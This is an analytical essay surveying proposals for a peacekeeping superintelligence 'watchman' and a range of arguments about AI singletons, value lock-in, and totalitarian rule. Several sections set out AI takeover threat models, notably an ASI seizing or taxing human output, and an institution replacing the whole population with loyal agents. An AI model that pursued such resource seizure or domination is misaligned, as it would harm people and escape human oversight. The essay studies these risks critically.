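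He says even less about other kinds of lock-in and gives only one example, an authoritarian regime that uses AI to entrench itself. This duty is probably the broadest of the seven. To carry it out, the watchman would have to decide when a government's use of AI in its police, courts or elections had become permanent, and then intervene inside the country. The duty is also hard to reconcile with the claim that every major power would welcome the watchman, since some of the governments whose support it needs are authoritarian.

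As an example of underhanded bargaining, Neyman imagines the United States threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Threats like this are often private, so the watchman would presumably have to listen in on confidential diplomacy. It would also need a rule for telling extortion from ordinary pressure, such as a threat to raise tariffs.

### How countries would agree on it and change it

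Neyman hopes the major powers would first negotiate a list of the watchman's duties, much like the "model spec" an AI company writes to describe how its models should behave. He hopes they would then get enough access to the project to check that the watchman's trainers had followed this document and had not hidden a backdoor in the system. He isn't sure this much openness is realistic, but thinks a situation about half as good, in which the powers mostly trust the process, might be.

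Neyman is optimistic about the first stage because of the United States Constitution. The American states disagreed about the slave trade and about whether large and small states should have equal representation, but they needed a union badly enough to compromise. He expects the same of countries that want to survive a dangerous period, especially if AI systems help them find a deal. He accepts that a deal could require large concessions. China might sign only if the watchman allowed it to invade Taiwan, which Neyman would find sad but perhaps necessary. The American compromise over slavery is an imperfect precedent, since it ended in a civil war.

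No list of duties could cover every case, so somebody would have to interpret it. Neyman suggests a body like a court, made up of humans, AI systems or humans with AI assistants. Or the watchman could settle unclear cases itself, by simulating what a specified panel of people would agree on or by working out a fair bargain between the world powers, weighted by their strength. The bargaining rule might be easier for strong countries to accept, but it would serve weak ones badly. In a dispute over Taiwan, for example, it would give far more weight to China than to the people who live there.

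Changing the watchman's duties or retiring it would be difficult and would need a consensus of the major powers. Neyman doesn't want the rule to name these powers, because the United States and China might not be important in 100 years. Naming them could then look as strange as a treaty that still gave the Vatican great influence would look today. But without named powers, the rule needs another test for which countries count, and he doesn't propose one.

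Under Neyman's consensus rule, the watchman also stays by default, so a single major power that liked the arrangement could keep it going forever. This weakens his claim that it would lock in almost nothing, although he says that the powers should take care to avoid wording that has this effect. MacAskill and Hadshar, by contrast, would give the first AGI project a fixed term, after which its members must renegotiate.

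Neyman sees the watchman as transitional. Countries might later form a world government, much as the American states formed a union, and the watchman would allow this as long as nobody was forced to join. The new government could decide, for example, whether to build a Dyson sphere (a vast array of collectors around the Sun) and how to share the energy. Neyman first set out to write something like a constitution for this government, but concluded that people with much smarter AI advisers could do it better later.

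### Other versions

The watchman could be made up of several AI systems, with separate ones to guard against biological weapons, stop unsafe AI and mediate between countries. Or the systems could divide power, with one deciding what to do, another checking that the decision is within the watchman's remit, and a third carrying it out.

If the United States and China could not agree on a single system, they might each build one. Neyman suggests that the Chinese watchman could oversee the United States and its allies while the American one oversaw everyone else. He notes that they could deadlock if the American watchman tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese watchman tried to stop the American one. Nozick considers a similar case of two evenly matched firms, which he treats as a single system once they accept a common court. The two watchmen might likewise count as one singleton,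 but only if they had an agreed way of settling disputes.

A weaker watchman would rely on diplomacy, which might be the only option if countries refused to give it the forces to shoot down missiles. It could not stop a country determined to invade, so it would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. If countries didn't fully trust their AI systems, and AI was improving gradually, Neyman would consider an ordinary treaty that let the major powers build stronger systems step by step while checking one another's training methods.

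### Objections

Several commenters on Neyman's post doubted that "keeping the peace" was clear enough to enforce. One asked what the watchman would do if China sent police officers, not an army, to arrest people in Taiwan. Neyman would settle foreseeable disputes explicitly in the treaty and leave the rest to whoever interprets it. This could work, but the meaning of "aggression" would then depend partly on what the most powerful signatories had demanded.

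The same reader asked about a state that commits genocide against a regional group trying to secede. Neyman lists genocide among the catastrophes the watchman should prevent, so national borders would not protect the killers. Brutal oppression that falls short of genocide is a harder case. If the watchman ignored it but still stopped foreign armies from crossing the border, it would be protecting the oppressors from outside intervention. It could instead treat the oppression as a kind of lock-in and intervene, but then it would be judging how countries govern themselves.

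Another problem is what would replace war when negotiations fail. When countries negotiate today, each knows that the other could fight if the talks fail, and this affects what they will accept. If the watchman bans war, there has to be a different fallback. On Earth, one commenter suggested, it could be that everyone keeps what they already own. Nobody owns space yet, so there is no similar fallback there, and a country might reject any version of the watchman whose fallback leaves it worse off than it would be without one. The major powers might then have to settle who gets what in space before they could build the watchman, even though its purpose was to let them put off that decision.

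Neyman's ban on early claims provides a temporary fallback in which nobody gets anything, but this favours whichever country can wait most easily.

A country could also do serious harm without using force. One commenter imagined a superintelligence under American control using propaganda to try to disrupt Chinese culture, or a Chinese one doing the same to the United States. If the peacekeeping superintelligence stepped in, it would have to decide which kinds of persuasion are legitimate, and a small mistake in that rule might itself have permanent effects. If it did not, one country might take over another's politics without breaking the peace.

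The same commenter mentioned gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because governments and companies come to depend on AI instead of on them. The watchman would not prevent this, because it involves no attack. It might make the problem easier to solve, though, because states that no longer feared invasion would be under less pressure to hand everything over to AI to keep up with their rivals.

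Some readers wanted a shorter list. One called several of the duties "poison pills" that would drive away the countries whose support the plan needs, since no major nation would willingly give up invasion as a last resort or its methods of putting pressure on others. He also thought the rule about space was unnecessary, because Spain and Portugal divided up the non-European world in the Treaty of Tordesillas and other countries mostly ignored it. But they could ignore it because Spain and Portugal could not occupy everything they had claimed, and self-copying probes might be able to occupy everything their makers claimed. Still, the general case for a shorter list seems right. Another commenter thought that preventing rival superintelligence and self-replicating weapons would be far less troublesome than general peacekeeping. A watchman with just those two duties would be very close to a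 minimal singleton.

Readers also doubted that the watchman would be as impartial as Neyman needs it to be. One observed that powerful countries have rarely deferred to neutral human judges, even though it should be possible to find such judges, and wondered whether an AI judge would be better. He thought the more important gain might be an enforcer that would not use its surveillance for other purposes. Another cited emergent misalignment, the finding that training an AI model in one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general. He inferred that a model trained to be a watchman would probably pick up other values too and so could not be politically neutral. He therefore thought that powers had to be divided between several systems, which Neyman offers only as an option.

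### Earlier and related proposals

Some writers leave it to the AI to decide how much to control. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2001) describes a "Transition Guide", a benevolent AI with abilities beyond those of any group of humans. It would have to decide "not only the future, but how much of the future should be decided", and it might even conclude that it should not acquire the power to do so. Yudkowsky thought it should acquire this power as fast as possible, but only if he was right that power corrupts humans and not minds in general. Alongside it he discusses the "Sysop", named after the system operator of a shared computer. The Sysop would in effect administer the physical world so that nobody could violate another person's rights. It would protect individuals directly, whereas Neyman's watchman leaves ordinary crime to governments.

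The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a less intelligent AI with much broader powers. The "AI Nanny" that Goertzel (2011) describes in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a huge number of robots, and be connected to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. It would prevent the development of any technology that threatened its work, but it would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of food, water and housing. After at most 200 years, it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

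Goertzel (2012), in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, reasons that technology will keep advancing whether or not anyone wants it to, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it, and that humans won't be able to monitor it all. He thinks an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely launch humanity into a good future. He also considers a Nanny designed to hold off superintelligence forever, but he thinks a permanent limit on new technology would be undesirable.

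LessWrong's *Nanny AI* entry reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a fully benevolent AI. Goertzel rejects a similar complaint because his Nanny would be strongly inclined against changing its goals or quickly increasing its intelligence. It would therefore not have to keep the same values while becoming far more intelligent, which he thinks is the hardest part. Neyman's watchman would have to do this, because it must keep improving itself to fulfill its duty to allow others better AI. Neyman's assumption that alignment is more or less solved therefore has to cover much more than Goertzel's would.

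The Nanny would also be strongly inclined to avoid anything that a large majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, whereas only the major powers could change the watchman's duties.

A leading group of countries could also make an agreement without giving power to an AI system. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a version by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Once it was clear that the United States would win the race to superintelligence, the US would promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of the technology. In return, they would accept a non-proliferation regime and safety rules. Aschenbrenner expects them to agree because they would know they had lost.

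This bargain covers less than Neyman's, since it has no separate provisions about space or underhanded negotiation. But one competitor would set the rules when the others had the least to bargain with. Neyman would rather the powers agree during the race. Amadori and colleagues add that supporters of such plans regard China as a serious contender, so they can't be confident that their own side will make the offer.

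Some of these plans also include pressing other countries to become more democratic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of an "eternal 1991" in which democracies keep the upper hand. A coalition that promised non-interference and then pushed for democratic reforms would probably be breaking its promise, and countries that had already given up their AI programmes could not enforce it.

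## The arguments for a regime that governs everything

Neyman's critics mostly wanted his watchman to do less, but there are also reasons to expect, or even want, a ruler that does far more. These reasons rest on three claims. A government with broad powers might be good because some problems may need one. An AI with open-ended goals might want to control everything, whether or not that was good for anyone. And a ruler might find that total control was the surest way to stay in power. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Bryan Caplan, for example, thinks total rule might last a very long time, and he wants to prevent it for that reason.

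### Problems that a protective regime would leave alone

The best argument for a regime with broad control starts with Bostrom's list of four coordination problems that may be unsolvable while many independent powers share the highest level of decision-making.

One argument for going beyond a minimal singleton concerns arms races, which could end in enormous destruction and are expensive even without war. A minimal singleton would remove the worst of the danger by banning weapons that could end civilisation, but countries would still spend money every year competing in tanks, missiles and drones. A regime that also kept the peace would remove most of the reason for this competition without controlling much else in people's lives.

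Another is a race to colonise space. In the economist Robin Hanson's model, colonists competing without a singleton burn up the "cosmic commons", the resources in space that nobody yet owns. A minimal singleton would control launches anyway, but if it ever allowed people to settle in space, someone would have to decide which expedition got which star and how much energy it could burn on the way. Neyman's ban on early claims only postpones these decisions.

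Bostrom worries about inequality because a state, a small elite or even one person might gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or take enormous amounts of resources. He thinks a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. A minimal singleton would block the most obvious way to gain such an advantage, building a rival superintelligence, but it would not stop someone from peacefully buying up most of the economy. If AI did most of the work, other people might have no wages to buy any of it back, and only taxes or some other form of sharing would help them.

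The last problem is that evolutionary competition can favour traits that nobody values, and Bostrom sees no firm reason to think that it will always push in a good direction. A singleton could change which traits help their owners to multiply, for example through the taxes and subsidies he proposed in 2004. This is the problem that a protective regime is least able to solve, because it involves no attack. To solve it, the regime would have to track who was reproducing, including AI systems that copied themselves, and decide which kinds of life were worth encouraging.

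None of these problems seems to require a regime that directs everything. Even the evolutionary one calls for taxes and perhaps some limits on copying, which a government could manage without choosing people's jobs or what they read. The list is therefore a good argument for a regime in the middle of the range. Someone arguing for total control would also have to claim that a wise enough ruler would make better decisions than people do in every part of life. A superintelligence might be able to run hospitals and schools better than anyone does now. But many people want to make some decisions themselves, even badly, and if the ruler turned out to be less wise than its makers thought, every part of life would suffer at once. Bostrom writes of singletons in general that when one goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. He also expects some types of singleton to add layers of bureaucracy, whose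 costs might outweigh the gains from coordination.

Caplan objects that people overestimate the problems. In extracts from his work that he posted on Econlib (2008), an economics website, he argues that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He says that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often became rich through gradual growth, while countries that waged total war on it often choked off growth and starved. His "particularly scary scenario" is that exaggerated fears of doomsday persuade countries to unite under a world government, which then becomes totalitarian. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, and admitted that this involved guesswork. His examples also involve human planners, who had poor information and made terrible mistakes with it.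 Whether an AI would do better is a separate question, and Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge is relevant to it.

### Why an AI might want everything

The second claim doesn't depend on whether anybody would benefit. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, sets out the usual argument before criticising it. Whatever an AI system is trying to do, it will probably do it better if it has more resources, keeps itself running and improves its own abilities. A robot cleaning a factory, for example, is more likely to succeed if it can collect the supplies it needs. AI safety researchers therefore expect systems with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

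An AI whose final goal has no upper limit can always use more resources. Bostrom's example is an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and converts first the Earth and then more and more of the universe into paperclips. People own land, metal and energy that such a system could use, and their bodies are made of useful material too. If the system is powerful enough to take what people have and gives no weight to their welfare, it has no reason to leave them anything, even if it does not hate them.

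This is a strong argument that an AI of this kind would want to control all resources, but it doesn't show that the AI would govern people. A paperclip maximiser would have no interest in what anyone read or whom they married. It would probably remove people if they were in its way and could otherwise ignore them. It would run their lives only if they were useful or dangerous to it. An AI with a more human goal, such as making everyone follow a particular religion, is more likely to become a maximal singleton in the full sense, because the goal itself is about how people live.

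The AI might also hold back for its own reasons. Thompson cites a 2018 paper by the economist Joshua Gans, which argues that a paperclip maximiser might not try to seize everything, because it would have to delegate the work to other AI systems it might be unable to control. Thompson considers the harder case, in which the ASI can control its helpers.

### The ASI as a rational autocrat

The ASI in Thompson's model gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips, which takes zinc, and people own the zinc. Thompson then makes the situation worse for people step by step.

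At the start, governments can still punish the ASI. The ASI would rather steal zinc unpunished than buy it, but it would rather buy zinc than steal it and be punished. It therefore buys zinc as long as people would actually carry out the threat of punishment. They would do so only if punishing the ASI harmed them less than the theft did, so some small thefts would go unpunished.

In the next case, the ASI is too strong to punish, but equally strong ASIs control the neighbouring areas. People can move some of their production to a rival's area, so a patient ASI will "skim", or take little enough that people stay.

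The most important case here is a single ASI that rules alone over people who cannot leave. Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a society has an "encompassing interest" in how much it produces. If the ASI takes everything this year, people will have little reason to produce much next year. It can do better by taking a share and leaving people enough to keep producing.

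Let S be what the ASI gets in the first period if it seizes everything, s the smaller amount it gets in each later period, and T the tax it could collect in every period, with S greater than T and T greater than s. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the ASI's patience: a gain in the next period is worth δ times as much to it as the same gain now. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

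δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose seizure would bring in 100 now and 10 in every later year, while a tax would bring in 40 a year. The threshold for δ is then 60/90, or two-thirds. An ASI with a δ of 0.9 would value the tax at 400 and seizure at 190, so it would tax. An ASI with a δ of 0.5 would value the tax at 80 and seizure at 110, so it would seize everything.

Thompson expects a real ASI to be patient, because it would have no natural lifespan and could keep backups of itself. It might even limit its own powers, for example by committing to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people would feel safe enough to produce more.

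In the bleakest case, the ASI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because several ASIs have shaky claims to the same zinc. People can respond by producing only enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the ASI is patient enough, it will pay them in advance to produce more. Otherwise, it will ignore them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if the ASI is impatient and people can neither punish it nor leave.

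Most of this depends on human output remaining valuable to the ASI. Thompson defends that assumption in a footnote with the idea of comparative advantage. Even if the ASI were better than people at producing zinc, it might gain by leaving the zinc to them and using its processing power for something more valuable, such as interstellar engineering. This is reasonable while the ASI's own capacity is scarce. But an ASI that could build more machines would compare people with the machines it could run on the same land, metal and energy. If AI could do every task as cheaply as a person, as *AGI and Lock-in* assumes, the ASI would probably favor the machines.

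If machines replaced the people after a seizure, the later income s would no longer be small. Once s is at least as large as T, the condition for taxing fails for every δ below 1, because the ASI gains at the start and loses nothing afterwards. The ASI's patience would then no longer protect anyone, and might even make things worse, since a patient ASI would be more willing to pay the initial cost of replacing people for a higher income later.

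Thompson briefly considers an ASI that needs nothing from humans. It would have little reason to steal, but it might still do great damage, for example by polluting. People might be able to pay it to stop if the deal were easy enough to define and enforce, though it is hard to see what they could offer an ASI that wants nothing they have.

Even if the assumption holds, the model limits how much the ruler takes but has little bearing on how much it governs. A regime that took 40 per cent of everyone's output could still tell everyone what to do. Thompson accepts that slavery fits the same logic, and suggests that a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output in the long run. The model is therefore a serious objection to the idea that a powerful ASI must take everything, but it is compatible with total rule.

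### Whether total rule lasts longest

The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last long. In extracts from his chapter that he posted on Econlib (2005), Caplan notes that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years, that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy after Mao's death. He asks whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or whether this was only luck.

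Caplan's answer centres on succession. A regime lasts only if each new leader believes in it, but potential leaders have to know about the outside world, because otherwise the country falls dangerously behind its rivals. What they learn can make them lose their faith, as it did Soviet party members. Caplan calls this the "totalitarian dilemma". A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no rivals to keep up with and no richer countries to envy. He therefore sees the main dangers as any technology that helps to solve the problem of succession and any political movement towards world government.

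*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, examines more generally why governments have failed to last and whether the same causes would still operate after AGI.

| Cause of change | Past examples | What could remove it | Does removing it require total rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century; a visit by an American fleet in 1853 led Japan to take up guns again | One power that dominates the whole world | No |
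| Ageing and death | New leaders changed course after Stalin and Mao | Medicine that stops ageing, or AI agents with stored copies | No |
| New technology and values | Farming favoured hierarchy; the printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A lead so large that no invention could help a weak group to overtake it, or an end to major inventions | Possibly, if new ideas could change the ruler's own values |
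| Coups and revolts | Armies and security forces turned against rulers or stood aside | Loyal AI agents in place of soldiers and police | No, if the agents stay loyal |

It is unclear how much difference the death of leaders makes. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But *AGI and Lock-in* also cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, unpublished at the time, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both may be right. Most dictators probably lose power to a coup, a revolt or a war before they die, whereas the Soviet and Chinese parties were secure enough for their leaders to die in office, so succession mattered more. AI would have to remove several causes of downfall at once to keep an ordinary dictatorship in power much longer.

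On the assumptions of *AGI and Lock-in*, AI could do this mainly through dominance and loyal agents, and a minimal singleton would have both. It could defeat invaders and rebels as well as a total regime could. Broader control, such as running the schools, would give a total regime an advantage only where people's beliefs could still affect who ruled or what the ruler wanted.

The clearest example is a regime with humans at the top. If a small group of people controlled the AI agents, Caplan's worry about secret sceptics would still apply to that group and to anyone who might join it, so the regime would have a reason to control what they learned. The speed of change might be another reason for control. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AGI could change technology and society so fast that biological humans would see a lot of turmoil in a single year. Leaders who only wanted to stay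 in power for their own lifetimes might then need much more stability than past leaders did, and controlling research is one way to slow change.

History gives another reason to doubt that rulers need total control to survive. In *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Caplan writes that the brutal regimes of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians, but that only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to keep power. He argues that the main purpose of the brutality was to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. If this is right, these regimes controlled so much because of what their leaders wanted, and a future ruler with similar aims might govern everything even if it didn't need to. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the subject, lists advanced AI, surveillance, autonomous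 weapons and cyber warfare among the technologies that could soon make such rule permanent, but considers this less likely than some other global catastrophes.

### What total rule would have to run

A total regime would have to run farms, factories and power stations, allocate what they produced, control what people could learn and say, manage who was born, and enforce all of this. A merely dominant institution needs loyal agents only for the work its own survival depends on, such as producing its energy, whereas a total regime also has to do or direct everyone else's work. Scale alone is probably not an obstacle, since the Chinese government already administers nearly a fifth of the world's population, and *AGI and Lock-in* finds no fundamental barrier to doing the same for the whole planet.

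Allocation is harder. An article from the Foundation for Economic Education traces one objection to a 1922 book by the economist Ludwig von Mises. If the state owns everything and abolishes markets, there are no prices, and without them planners can't compare costs or tell which use of a resource is best. Socialist economists replied that economists could already describe a market in equilibrium, which suggested that a planner could calculate the right prices.

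Friedrich Hayek answered in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that planners would find calculation easier than gathering the facts they needed. Those facts are scattered among millions of people, many of whom know only that a certain machine is idle or that a certain customer will accept a substitute. The facts change all the time and are often hard to write down. Prices let people adjust to them without anyone having to collect them. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people everywhere use less of it without knowing why. On this view, a regime that tried to run the whole economy from the centre would run it badly, however clever its planners were.

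AI might partly solve the planning problem that Hayek described. A regime with sensors in every factory and a watcher for every person could collect much of what used to be local knowledge and process it far faster than a ministry could. But some of the relevant facts come into existence only when people choose. If the regime assigns all the flats, nobody can observe how much a person would give up for a bigger one. An economy full of AI systems would also be far more complicated to plan than the one Hayek had in mind.

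The better reply is that the regime would not have to collect the knowledge. Hayek argued against making all the decisions in one place, but agents who share a goal can make decisions in millions of places. A loyal AI agent running a factory could use what it knew about that factory, and the agents could trade with one another at their own prices. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with a complicated goal would probably want a central source to interpret the goal, as far as communication allowed, and the other agents to follow that interpretation. The regime could then decentralise its knowledge without giving up control. It would still be worse than a free market at finding out what its subjects wanted, but that would matter to the regime only if it cared what they wanted.

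A total regime could also survive being inefficient, because it would have no richer neighbour. Hayek's objection is therefore a good reason to expect total rule to make people poorer, but a much weaker reason to expect it to collapse.

A world regime could control information more easily because it would have no foreign broadcasts to block. But people could still compare the regime with the past, so it might have to control history books and private memories too. Bostrom thinks a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within.

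Caplan's chapter goes furthest on reproduction. In extracts he posted on Econlib in 2015, he notes that political orientation has a significant genetic component. A fairly moderate totalitarian regime could use genetic tests to keep natural sceptics out of the ruling party. A more ambitious one could sterilise or murder them, or take over reproduction entirely, breeding loyal citizens in test tubes and raising them in state orphanages. Caplan thinks the chance of a secret sceptic reaching the top would soon become extremely small.

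Breeding for loyalty might not be easy. One of his readers, who had a background in dog breeding, pointed out that many traits depend on many genes, and that breeders who select for one trait often get another they didn't want, such as deafness in white German shepherds. The programme would also be unnecessary if AI agents held the important positions, because there would be no human succession to protect. It makes most sense for a human elite that wants to keep ruling in person for generations.

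The main obstacle to enforcement would be cost. Finnveden and colleagues estimate in *AGI and Lock-in* that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent enough computer chips to match, or probably exceed, the processing power of a human brain. Using that much computing power to watch one person around the clock would cost nearly $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. At those rates, the cost would fall to between roughly $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion after one decade. Finnveden and colleagues also expect AGI to speed up this decline and make the world much richer, so they conclude that constant surveillance would take only a small part of what the economy could produce.

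### Replacing the population

The most extreme option is to replace the regime's subjects. Finnveden and colleagues write in *AGI and Lock-in* that a militarily dominant institution whose goals did not depend on humans at all could in principle replace the entire population with stably aligned agents. Everyone alive would then share its goal, so nobody would try to end its rule. Caplan's test tubes would have a similar effect over several generations, by replacing potential objectors with people who would not object.

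Finnveden and colleagues describe killing everyone as "wildly beyond the requirements for stability", because the threat from opponents would already be close to zero. Going on strike would achieve nothing against loyal agents, so opponents would have to do something destructive, and any serious attempt would probably take a long series of actions, many visibly dangerous. An institution that watched people closely might miss one action, but it would very likely notice the others, and it could correct its mistakes each time.

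This is convincing as a claim about what stability requires, but it offers people little protection. A ruler that valued human life even slightly would have no reason to kill everyone for such a small gain in safety. A ruler that gave it no value would lose nothing by killing everyone and, by the resource argument, would also gain the land and energy people were using. Replacing people with its own agents would not make the regime perfectly safe, since those agents might change their goals.

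## The view that no single ruler would last

Most human institutions that survive for centuries end up with goals their founders would not recognise, and some writers expect institutions run by AI agents to do the same. Value drift is the usual term for this gradual change in goals. A singleton whose values drifted might break up, or it might stay in power and rule in a way its makers would have hated.

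### Why a ruler might come apart

*God Hates Singletons*, a 2023 essay in Palladium magazine, makes the most sweeping case against lasting singletons. It claims that no agent could rule the world and keep both its values and its unity, and that even the ruler of a smaller territory would eventually lose them.

Values are hard to keep because they depend on concepts, and a powerful ruler changes the world that its concepts describe. The essay gives the example of liberty, an idea that was fairly clear to Americans in the eighteenth century but has become ambiguous and in some ways harmful because of its success. People cope by letting their values shift and finding out which new ones work. A machine meant to guard a fixed set of values couldn't do that, and it would probably transform the world much faster than the American founders did. If its makers told it to protect people, it might soon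 have to decide whether a copied mind is a person.

Unity is hard to keep because a ruler that doesn't know which of two strategies is better may have to try both. The essay gives the example of choosing between an industrial economy and a more ecological one, and predicts that a superintelligence will face similar choices, such as between something like factories and self-replicating nanotechnology. Theory may not settle such questions, so someone has to build both systems and compare them. Each system then uses land and energy, and its plans interfere with the other's. Specialisation also makes unity hard to keep, since an army, a spy agency and a big city may agree about what the state is for and still fight over its budget.

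The essay concludes that "taking over the world is fatal" because a singleton has no foreign enemies to give its factions a reason to cooperate. Each faction would try to gain independence from the others, and sooner or later some of them would go to war. The winners would keep only the values that had helped them win.

This argument fits human officials better than AI agents. Officials have careers and loyalties of their own, while agents copied from one system might have no private interests. The copies would still disagree about facts, because agents running the army would know different things than agents running the spy agency. But agents that wanted the same outcome would have a reason to accept a common judge's ruling, even when it went against them. The essay's prediction therefore requires an agent that runs an army to start wanting what is good for the army. That is possible, but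 it would be value drift, so the argument about unity depends on the argument about values.

The essay also appeals to mathematics. For about twenty years, Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for designs that would provably keep their goals and cooperate with their own copies. One idea was for two agents to read each other's source code and each prove that the other would cooperate. The essay calls this programme a failure and suggests that a family of theorems explains why. Gödel's incompleteness theorems, for example, imply that a consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. By Löb's theorem, such a system can prove "if I can prove this, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. An agent that relied on proofs would therefore struggle to show that a successor that reasoned the same way was trustworthy.

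These theorems rule out certain general guarantees, such as a method that can check every program, but engineers can still check particular programs. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that an institution could keep its goals with high probability, which doesn't require it to prove everything about itself. The essay itself calls the mathematical results "suggestive". The researchers' lack of success is probably better evidence, but it shows that the problem was too hard for a small group of humans, whereas a dominant institution would have many AI researchers working on it.

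The essay allows one partial exception for values that come directly from a system's need to survive and spread. These can be fairly stable, though even they often break down. An institution's desire to keep power is close to a value of this kind, so the institution might lose its founders' religion or its respect for elections and still want to rule, unless each faction came to want power for itself. If so, the essay gives more reason to doubt that a singleton would keep its original form than to doubt that it would stay in power. Either way, the essay predicts that AGI, if it works, will make humans extinct.

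### Immortality and rot

Robin Hanson agrees that values are unlikely to last, but his evidence comes mostly from ordinary organisations. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022) reviews William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which argues that AGI could make lock-in possible, partly because software can survive changes of hardware indefinitely. Hanson replies that immortality guarantees neither a takeover nor stable values. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Biologists long considered bacteria immortal, but bacteria compete fiercely and none rules the rest. Hanson also doubts that a single AI system could suddenly outgrow everyone else.

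Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* compares world government to software, which can last forever but "consistently rots". As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines and customers, its once-separate parts come to depend on one another, and each change becomes harder. Programmers can tidy up the structure for a while, but they almost always end up replacing a large system with a new one. Legal systems also grow more tangled, and emperors such as Justinian have occasionally had to simplify them. Older firms are no more likely to die in a given year than younger ones, but they tend to grow more slowly. Hanson later added a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that ancient states also decayed with time.

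Industries and ecosystems often keep improving while the firms and organisms within them decay. Hanson asks whether a world government would be more like the larger systems or their members, and leaves the question open. A singleton has no competitor to replace it, so it looks more like a single firm. But a singleton that let many different societies compete under it might keep some of the advantages of an industry.

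Software rot differs from damage to stored information because it can happen even when every bit of an old program is intact. Someone can restore a clean early version, but that version no longer suits the machines and people around it. To avoid both problems, an institution would have to keep both the program and the world around it from changing.

Hanson still sees a danger in central power. MacAskill would like humanity to spend centuries in a "long reflection", safe from disaster and free to debate its values before doing anything irreversible. Hanson thinks any authority strong enough to protect this debate and limit competition might itself make values permanent. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such an authority than under competition.

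### Competition as a source of change

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, has argued that this may be the most important century in human history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls lock-in one of the two weakest parts of his case. He thinks technology could remove most of what has disrupted past societies, such as the deaths of leaders. But a government with complete control at home might still have to change because another government could attack it.

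Karnofsky suggests several ways this competitive pressure could end. The first developer of very advanced AI might turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress, and take over. The major powers might instead divide up the galaxy and agree not to encroach on one another, or settlements in space might turn out to be easier to defend than to attack. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives a similar list: a world government, strong coordination between many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Without any of these, Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid a future that almost no one would have chosen.

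Competition may not produce variety either. Karnofsky thinks competition might favour beings that do little except work and fight for resources, so the long-run result could be easy to predict even if no one ruled. He contrasts this outcome with a government that chooses what to lock in, and with "true dynamism", in which the future stays open, perhaps because people have deliberately protected diversity.

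He also argues that lock-in becomes likely given enough time. A society that rejects lock-in can still choose it in any later year, but one that chooses it may never be able to reverse the decision. If the chance of choosing permanent lock-in is 0.1 per cent each year, the chance that it has happened is about 63 per cent after a thousand years and more than 99.99 per cent after ten thousand. This assumes that the annual chance never falls to zero and that lock-in really is permanent, which the sceptics deny. MacAskill's essay for Forethought is more cautious about the near future. MacAskill isn't confident that lasting lock-in will occur, but expects the variance in how valuable the future could be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

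Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, think writers on lock-in underestimate how well markets and democracy correct early imbalances. Marx saw real pressures towards low wages and concentrated wealth, but did not foresee the welfare state. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its global market today. Goldstein and Salib expect whoever first claims resources in space to lose their lead too. Owners would trade with people who could use the resources better, and owners who held out too long would encourage others to invent substitutes.

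This is a good reason not to assume that an early economic lead will last. It is a much weaker reason to expect an institution that already has a decisive strategic advantage to lose its power. The American government could break up Standard Oil because it was stronger than the company, and Standard Oil could not use an army to stop people from inventing substitutes.

### How an institution could protect its goals

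In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues distinguish storing a goal from keeping agents loyal to it. Storage is much easier. A computer can keep several copies of each bit (a 0 or a 1) and regularly reset them all to the majority value. The chance that random damage changes most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows.

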